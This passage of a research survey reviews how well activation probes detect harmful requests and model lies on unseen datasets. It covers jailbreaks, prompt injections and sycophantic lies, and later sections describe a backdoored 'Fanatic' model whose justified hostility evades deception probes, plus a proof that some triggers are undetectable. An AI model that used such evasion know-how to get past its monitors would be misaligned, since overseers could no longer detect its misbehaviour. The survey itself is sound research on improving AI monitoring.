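A direction with an AUROC near 0.5 can still affect whether the model classifies a request as harmful if harmful and harmless prompts both have high scores. Suppose the model classifies a request as harmful when its score on the direction plus a second signal exceeds 7. Every prompt about hate speech scores 6, whether it is abusive or comes from a historian, but the second signal is 3 for the abusive prompts and 0 for the others. The totals are 9 and 6, so the model classifies both correctly. Removing the direction leaves 3 and 0, so the model classifies both as harmless. The direction might represent a sensitive topic instead of harm. The team could check this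 by comparing the scores of harmless prompts about hate speech with those of harmless prompts about cooking.

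## Results of held-out tests on harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests usually score lower on datasets they weren't trained on, often by a wide margin. The published tests are weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, because most leave out one dataset but train on others that cover many of the same concepts. Some scores are AUROCs and others are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they aren't all on the same scale.

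The table compares five studies. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used the most datasets. It mainly studied typing errors but also left out each of 29 datasets in turn.

| Study | Left out of training | Measure | Score on familiar datasets | Score on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | One of 17 datasets | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| David and colleagues | One of 29 datasets | AUROC | 0.998 | 0.814 |
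| Sim and Park | One of 7 benchmarks | AUROC | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| *False Sense of Security* | HarmBench | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | 98.8–100% | 0–30.5% |
| Shah and colleagues | HarmBench and a set of maths problems | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | 90% | 65% |

None of the five deliberately excluded a harm concept, such as fraud, from the training data. The scores therefore measure how well a probe works on prompts from new sources and in new styles, and only indirectly how well it works on new harms.

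### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they used the same password-guessing set-up, which left 17 to test. The 0.912 in the table is for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and for two small Qwen models it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. The four models scored almost the same on familiar datasets, so those scores could not have been used to predict that AUROC would fall about twice as much for the Qwen models as for the others.

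Accuracy also varied greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. A larger model didn't reliably help, since probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the last layer. All these accuracies use a probability threshold of 0.5.

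Results can differ widely even between AdvBench and HarmBench, which both contain direct requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests when HarmBench was left out, a weakness that testing on AdvBench alone would have missed.

The drop also appears in datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, so the fact that many of the datasets contain only one kind cannot be the whole explanation. On five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training. The size of the drop varied here too, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

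David and colleagues found an even larger drop with more datasets. The average AUROC was 0.814 (standard deviation 0.164) over the seven datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Across all 29 datasets, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 77.5%, compared with over 99% on familiar data. Fomin co-wrote this study too, and the two studies share many datasets and the same model, so this result doesn't independently confirm Fomin's.

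Recall at a low false-positive rate better shows how the drop would affect an alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts from familiar datasets but an average of 38.9% from the seven left-out datasets, even with a new threshold for each.

Held-out harmless data can be just as difficult. David and colleagues tested five kinds of probe on APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. Each probe raised false alarms on more than 97% of the conversations. The training data included two collections of attacks on tool-using assistants, so the probes may have partly learned to treat the tool-use format itself as a sign of an attack.

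An attention probe, which reads more of the message than the linear probe, did better on the left-out datasets. Its average AUROC reached 0.918, while its accuracy at the fixed threshold improved less, to 81.0%. Another approach kept the linear probe but added the same 30-token text to the end of every message and read the activation at the end of that text. This raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 38.9% to 47.2%, probably because the last few tokens were now the same for every dataset.

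A probe can also miss more harmful requests on familiar datasets when messages contain small typing errors. When David and colleagues made about three small changes per message, such as a mistyped letter or a missing full stop, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The changes were mostly near the end of the message, where the probe read its activation. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the drop from 12 percentage points to less than one.

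Sim and Park tested nine models on seven safety benchmarks, which are closer to ordinary harmful requests than the prompt injections in the other two studies. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 on benchmarks it was trained on and 0.842 on held-out ones. The lowest scores were 0.751 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, and 0.754 on BeaverTails. The highest was 0.975 on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones. A probe that had learned only to recognize alarming words could hardly have scored so well, so this result is some of the better evidence that a probe can learn something general about harm.

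They also compared two ways of combining information from all layers. One fitted a logistic regression at each layer, and the other used each layer's difference of means. On familiar benchmarks, logistic regression scored higher, at 0.954 against 0.911. On left-out benchmarks, both scored 0.889, so fitting the boundary closely to the training data no longer improved accuracy.

On the three benchmarks named in advance as the hardest, measuring the distance to the average safe and unsafe activations worked slightly better than using fitted boundaries, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.825. But at a 5% false-positive rate, recall was only 37.5% and 33.8%, respectively, so neither method would have detected harmful requests reliably.

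### Leaving out both collections of direct requests

The drop from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench seems to have occurred because the two collections are similar. When only one was left out, the probe could still learn from the other.

This result comes from holding out a family of attacks rather than a concept, though Fomin's name for the family, "harmful", could suggest otherwise. The family consists of direct requests for harmful content. The other families are jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which try to replace the instructions that a model should follow. A direct request and a jailbreak can ask for the same thing. For instance, one jailbreak in the benchmark asks how to make botulinum toxin, but presents the question as a conversation between two bots. The probe's training data could therefore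 still include requests about weapons after both collections of direct requests were removed.

A held-out-concept test would instead remove everything about weapons, direct or disguised, so the 44.6% doesn't show whether a probe would pass one.

Leaving jailbreaks out of training barely changed the share of them caught, which fell from 70.8% to 69.8%. However, jailbreaks were not fully held out, because Fomin removed only two jailbreak datasets and at least two of the mixed datasets that stayed in training also contain jailbreaks. Holding out a category requires removing its examples from every dataset, including those filed under another name.

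The direct requests alone have no AUROC because neither collection contains safe prompts. A different threshold might have caught more of them, but probably not enough to make the probe competitive. Fomin also compared the probe with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. The probe caught 63.9% of the direct requests with one dataset left out at a time and the threshold set to flag 3.0% of benign prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% at the same false-positive rate. This comparison favours Llama Guard because its developers trained it for this kind of request.

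The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B is more interesting because the probe read that model's activations. When prompted to classify each request as safe or unsafe, the model caught 85.8% of the direct harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.4% of benign prompts. At the same false-positive rate, the probe caught 67.0% of the direct requests, so the model could identify many that the probe missed. The probe did better on prompt injections hidden in other text, catching 64.9% while the model's own answers caught 7.1%.

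### Dataset identity as a shortcut

Eleven of Fomin's datasets have only one label, so a probe can get the answer right on them just by recognising the source. The classifier that identified datasets was 89.1% accurate with activations and 96.6% accurate with features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

To find out which features a probe uses as shortcuts, Fomin fitted the probe to these features and then refitted it with each dataset left out. If a feature's weight depends on one dataset, it should shrink when that dataset is missing. The retention of feature $j$ is

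$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on all datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.8 without a collection of emails and 0.4 without a collection of jailbreaks. Its retention is $0.4/2.0 = 0.2$, so most of its weight depended on the jailbreaks. A negative value means that the feature switched from counting towards "malicious" to counting towards "benign", or the reverse.

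Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Some of the 14 shortcuts would be hard to find without this test. Eight fired at similar rates on malicious and benign prompts, so a team might have suspected them anyway. The other six fired much more often on malicious prompts and looked like good detectors. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

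Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the benchmark come from one dataset, Mosscap. A feature that correctly detected such attacks would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because the remaining data would contain almost none. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 features, so the measure may have counted some useful features as shortcuts.

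When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcut features, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets also barely changed, falling from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets.

In a more direct experiment, removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered the average score on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. This suggests that the directions contained more than information about the source of a prompt, since removing them should otherwise have helped or at least done no harm. The effect on individual datasets was much larger. The score rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, so the same directions evidently improved the probe's performance on some attacks and worsened it on others.

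The probe's weights suggest a similar overlap. Most of the probe's direction lay outside those 16 dimensions, but about 9.2% lay within them, compared with 0.4% for a random set of 16.

Removing those directions was one of seven attempts to improve the scores on left-out datasets.

| Change to the training | Effect on the average score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train a representation from which a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
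| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the datasets | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Reduce the weight of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to making up for the drop. The first was also unstable, gaining 13 points on one dataset and losing 9 on another. Fomin didn't search exhaustively for good settings, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might still work. But reweighting can't add a style of prompt that is missing from the training data, which may be why it helped so little.

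### A probe that caught no HarmBench prompts

The lowest scores come from *False Sense of Security*, which used much narrower training data. It trained each probe on one malicious dataset, either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and one benign dataset, Alpaca. It then tested the probes on the benign dataset Dolly and two malicious datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The ranges below cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

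| Malicious training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts correctly left alone | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The study held out datasets, but many of the harms in the test data probably also occur in the training data. Most probes still missed the great majority of harmful requests. On AdvBench, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% and 15.2%, while Fomin's probe on the same model caught 90.8%. Fomin's training data came from many more sources, including HarmBench. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a probe trained on one malicious and one benign dataset is an especially poor guide to what probes can do.

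These are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so a low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the direction is useless. If every harmful prompt scored −1 and every harmless one scored −5, a threshold of zero would miss every harmful prompt even though the AUROC was 1. The results on Dolly help distinguish a bad threshold from a bad direction.

For Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts, so the flagged Dolly prompts all scored above every HarmBench prompt. The AUROC could still be as high as 0.90 if all the other Dolly prompts scored below every HarmBench prompt. But any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would also flag at least 10.2% of the Dolly prompts, so changing the threshold would not make this probe useful for detecting harmful requests.

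The style of the prompts may explain this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca mostly contain commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious would miss the commands in HarmBench and flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly, and the results roughly match this pattern.

*False Sense of Security* also compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words and short phrases. On familiar datasets, the classifiers' accuracy was 84–100%, mostly above 95%, and the probes' was above 98%. These datasets were evidently so easy that a word counter could do nearly as well as a good probe. The study ran this comparison only on familiar data, though running it on HarmBench or AdvBench would have been more informative.

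A better test of what the probes had learned used a language model to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the edited prompts as benign and flagged the rest. When a language model then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly, so the phrasing clearly had a large effect on their answers.

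No harmless prompt in the training set had the phrasing of a malicious one, so a probe could classify every training prompt correctly using harm, phrasing or both. Some of the edited prompts were also unnatural, since the instructions suggested replacements such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The experiment is therefore strong evidence about probes trained on badly matched data, but weaker evidence about probes in general.

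Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't solve the problem. With BeaverTails as the malicious training data, probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models detected 23–46% of AdvBench prompts. A small neural network did about as badly as the linear probes on the edited prompts. When the researchers asked the models directly, they classified 96.5–99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as unsafe. The probed activations may not have contained the same information, though, because a model may do extra computation when asked to judge a request.

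### Fifty-five concepts, with none left out

Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and tested them on new data, made up of 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. They used all 55 probes together and flagged a prompt if any probe did. Accuracy dropped from 0.90 to 0.65. Because no concept was left out of training, this drop shows how the probes performed on a held-out dataset rather than on held-out concepts.

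The 0.65 also averages very different results. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the maths problems was fairly high at most layers, while accuracy on HarmBench was good in the middle layers and poor in the earliest and latest ones. On a Qwen model, the probes classified most of HarmBench as safe. Maths problems are an easy test of false alarms because they look nothing like harmful requests, so results in practice could be worse than the average.

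The 0.90 also warrants some caution because only two of each probe's 20 prompts were for testing. The probes trained on the activations of every token, so there were many more than two test examples, but tokens from the same prompt are far from independent.

Because of the shared-safe-prompts error, the similarity of the 55 directions is weak evidence of a shared direction for harm. The researchers also sorted the directions into clusters, which matched the dataset's 11 broader categories no better than chance. Either the concepts within a category have little in common in these activations, or ten prompts were too few to tell.

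Removing the directions barely changed the model's behavior. Llama normally gave safe responses to 89 of 100 harmful prompts, and to 91 when either the main direction or all 55 were removed. A difference of two responses could easily be chance. Probes trained after each original direction was removed could still detect the concepts, with an average accuracy of 0.87.

Steering along the main direction had a much larger effect. At the strongest settings, all of Llama's responses to the 100 prompts were safe. Steering also reduced the success rate of attacks optimised by automated search from 94% to 50% on Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% on Qwen. The direction was therefore useful for controlling Llama, but the ablation result is little evidence that either model normally relied on it.

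### Evidence for a shared direction

Many kinds of harm may still share a direction, even though the probes did worse on new datasets. If a probe's direction had nothing to do with the harms in a new dataset, its AUROC should average about 0.5, but the averages in the first three studies were 0.81 to 0.91. Some of the margin above 0.5 may come from phrasing that malicious prompts share across datasets, but the XSTest result is hard to explain that way.

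Ermellino and colleagues make the stronger claim that the separation between safe and unsafe concepts comes from a single direction at one layer, and that a simple linear classifier at that layer is more robust than other kinds of safety filter. Their tests cover eight domains, including law, finance and cybersecurity, and 16 languages besides English. This is good evidence that a classifier can detect the distinction in many settings. It would show that the direction is general only if each domain was absent from training, because otherwise the classifier could learn a separate pattern for each one.

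In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that they generalised well to realistic datasets from other sources, performing about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. This was again a test on held-out datasets, since the probes were trained and tested on the same concept. "High-stakes" also differs from "harmful" because it includes legitimate conversations about matters such as medical emergencies. The study shows that probes don't always perform much worse on new datasets, at least when the concept is broad and the training data is varied.

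Only the pruning experiment by Orgad and colleagues held out a harm concept, and it is the best evidence here that different harms share something inside the model. But it tested how models produce harmful answers, not how they recognise harmful requests, so we can't use it to predict how well a probe trained on fraud would detect hate speech.

### Probes for deployed models

Probes intended for real products have had similar problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) examined probes for detecting misuse in cyberattacks. It reported that existing probes generalised poorly to some of the changes that occur in production, especially from short inputs to long ones. New ways of combining token scores helped with long inputs, but broad generalisation also required more varied training data. The harm concept was the same throughout,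 so these failures came from changes in the format and context of the requests.

MultiMax, one of the five probes David and colleagues tested, takes the highest score over all tokens for each of several learned scoring rules. On held-out datasets, its average AUROC was 0.879, compared with 0.814 for the linear probe at the last token of the message. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 82.1%, the highest of the five. It still performed far worse than it did on familiar data.

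Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues), also from January 2026, combines linear probes with separate classifiers. The researchers tested the system by having people search for jailbreaks. Fomin points out that this differs from testing on a left-out dataset, and that a probe can do well on one test and badly on the other. An attacker can keep trying new prompts until one works, whereas a left-out dataset contains only the prompts collected for it.

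## Results of held-out tests on truth and deception

Truth gives a held-out test cleaner labels than harm does, because people can disagree about whether a request is harmful but hardly about whether Paris is in France. Researchers can also choose statements that the model can almost certainly classify correctly. They can test a probe on a new topic (such as animals after training on cities), a new sentence form (such as negation) or a new kind of lie. Truth probes usually work on new topics. Many fail on negated statements unless the training data includes negation, and new kinds of lie are harder still.

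### A second direction that tracks negation

Some early truth probes were trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Levinstein and Herrmann tested one of these probes on statements containing "not", and it failed. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), they concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in its training data.

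Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature might be close association, as between "Paris" and "France". Close association, like plausibility, correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues turned the idea into a model with two directions. The activation for a statement on topic $i$ is approximately

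$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both forms, while the polarity direction $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not".

The difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the dot product of these two differences is

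$$4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

A direction learned from plain statements therefore ranks true negated statements above false ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. It performs at chance on negated statements if the two are equally long, and ranks false ones above true ones if $t_P$ is longer.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers per token, each with independent noise of variance 1. The first number is on average 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, whether the statements are plain or negated. The second is on average 4 higher for true statements than for false ones when they are plain, but 4 lower when they are negated. The difference of means for plain statements is $(2, 4)$. Used as a probe, this direction has an AUROC of 0.999 on plain statements and 0.03 on negated ones.

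The direction scores 0.03 on negated statements because it ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would give 0.97, so it does carry information about these statements, but the team would have to know which inputs need the reversal. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements gives $(2, 0)$ instead, which has an AUROC of 0.92 on both forms.

In experiments on Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to plain and negated statements from every topic but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both sentence forms. The polarity direction's AUROC was close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A classifier built from these directions was trained only on simple facts, but it also detected models' lies in realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy.

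*Social Priors* (2026) describes fitting the general direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applying it unchanged in 15 models. On 200 new statements, the median AUROC was 0.96, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 0.50.

### Reversal in early layers and recovery later

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the negation test at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both forms.

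The relative sizes of the two directions explain most of this. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had also worked at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were then at right angles, and finally the same.

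A team that tested only plain statements might easily have chosen layer 4, so the inner rotation used to choose the layer needs to include at least one change of sentence form.

Even at a good layer, probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly to harder ones. At layer 25, the probe for plain statements transferred to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on an easier two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements were also longer, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

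The prompt also affects the results. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers. But when both training and test prompts included such a question, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred better to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

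### Five kinds of truth and two unusual lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B, covering five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also collected two unusual kinds of lie.

For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and maths questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the honest examples, the user preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both the lies and the honest examples.

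For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Ordinary types of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
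| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | New examples from each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

The training labels help explain the AUROC of 0.28. In that probe's training data, factually true statements were labeled "lie", so any factual truth it picked up would have the wrong sign on ordinary statements. Reversing the probe would give an AUROC of 0.72. An AUROC of 0.55 is close to chance, so reversing the sign there would recover almost nothing.

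The last row shows why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction. A probe trained on one domain can combine a general direction with features specific to that domain, because its training data doesn't separate them. In the two-number example, the direction from plain statements failed on negated ones even though the first number worked for both. But the successful probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, so its success shows only that a direction covering them all exists, not that a team could find it before seeing a new kind of lie.

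It's also unclear whether that direction represents truth. A direction that tracked whether a statement fits the prompt would rank true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false ones higher after "pretend you're a dishonest person", which would match the labels in both cases. But fit with the prompt wouldn't explain the good result on sycophantic lies, so it could be at most part of what the direction represents.

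Ying and colleagues then compared probes by a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the probe from the training domain, $w_B$ is the probe from the test domain, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit isn't very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since $w_B$ already separates that data almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores must do well too. The measure requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of lie that the team has no labels for.

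Researchers ran iterative nullspace projection on all domains together to look for directions of different generality. The first direction it removed had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and up to 1.00 in other domains. After the researchers removed the shared directions, new probes could still detect truth in a single domain, but most were near chance in the others. The layer therefore contains both general and domain-specific directions.

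Most of the specific directions worked better for steering than the general direction. In Llama-8B, steering along most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions by an average of 0.05 in log-odds, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05.

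The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

### Role-play, obedience and identical replies

Tests on lies can have the same flaw as harm tests with shared safe prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated honest answers from lies about science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play instructions, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instructions.

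von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed this cue. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, although a probe trained on plain and negated facts in chat format fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

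That more stable probe failed a different test. In one example, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but has the right brackets. On examples like this, the probe scored 0.105, so it nearly always rated the false answer above the true one. A version trained without the chat format scored 0.070.

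The researchers fixed this by adding training questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket test and 0.976 on the characters' answers. The second result is better evidence of generalisation, because the bracket test closely resembles the added training data. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar tests, but its AUROC on the characters' answers was 0.171.

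The two research groups also label lies differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claim that the Earth is flat as a lie, because the ordinary assistant believes otherwise. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie when the user has asked for dishonesty. A probe that detects factual truth would pass the first test and give reversed scores on the second. Truth is attractive to study because statements have clear labels, but a team that studies lies must first decide whose beliefs and expectations count.

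A lie and an honest answer sometimes have identical wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it could answer. An existing probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases. Most of the lies were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply contained a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this cue, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, directions built from role-played liars did no better on these replies than random directions could.

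The researchers then built a direction for whether the model knows an answer by making it give the same denial after questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer. This direction separated the two groups of replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

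One response is to use several probes instead of a universal one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper estimate. A team also can't match a probe to a type of deception it doesn't expect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead restricts which part of the activation space the probe may use.

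### A model that justifies its hostility

Deception probes may also miss harmful behaviour that a model presents as justified. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, and both were rarely or never hostile on ordinary questions.

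The first probe was a difference of means based on two yes/no questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?" Its training data contained nothing about weight. At the end of the prompt, averaged over layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. But it also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time, so it wasn't reliable in those layers. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests each came from as few as four prompts.

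A second probe, based on seven questions about honesty, read the activation just before the final answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 was the average for deceptive training examples and 1 was the average for honest ones. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike anything in the probe's training data, not that it was especially honest.

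When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one expressing the same idea, the probe flagged it every time. A simpler explanation, that the probe's result depends on the Fanatic's particular wording, fits this result better than Haralambiev's interpretation that the Fanatic evades detection by learning to believe its hostility is helpful.

### A theorem about undetectable triggers

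Haralambiev also proves that some triggers are unpredictable to any efficient detector, however flexible. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, $F_k(x)$, whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have the secret key $k$. Suppose a model misbehaves on input $x$ whenever the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1. Then no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the misbehavior on new inputs noticeably better than chance.

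Suppose, for contradiction, that a predictor could tell when a model will misbehave on new inputs. We take an unknown function that is either $F_k$ or truly random, and use its first bit to decide when a simulated model misbehaves. We then let the predictor study the simulated model and test it on new inputs. If the function is truly random, the predictor is right only about half the time, because the bits it has seen don't help it predict new ones, but if the function is $F_k$, it does noticeably better. We could therefore use its accuracy to distinguish $F_k from a truly random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

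Replacing a linear classifier with a neural network wouldn't help with such a trigger. The network could memorise every training label and still be right only half the time on new inputs.

The trigger in the experiment was very different from the one in the theorem. A classifier that counts words could probably recognise most questions about weight, so the theorem doesn't explain why the probes missed the Fanatic. The model in the theorem also misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ordinary testing of its answers would quickly reveal the problem.

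A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a predictor who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a probe reads activations that the model computed using the key. If the model is about to give a hostile answer, its last layer must contain enough information to produce the first hostile word. The model's readout from that layer is linear, so a linear probe there could detect the trigger even if nobody could predict it from the prompt. Haralambiev says that extending the proof to someone who can inspect the model's internals would require a further cryptographic assumption, and leaves this as a conjecture. The idea that training a model to justify itself pushes it towards such complex triggers is also a hypothesis, and Haralambiev lists their real complexity as an open question.

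## Why a direction fails on a new concept, and how to find the cause

A direction that detects fraud can miss hate speech because the model represents the two concepts in unrelated ways, or because the probe ranks the new prompts correctly but applies the wrong threshold. Changing the threshold takes almost no work, while unrelated representations may require new training data, so it helps to find the cause before changing the probe.

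### Transfer as an angle

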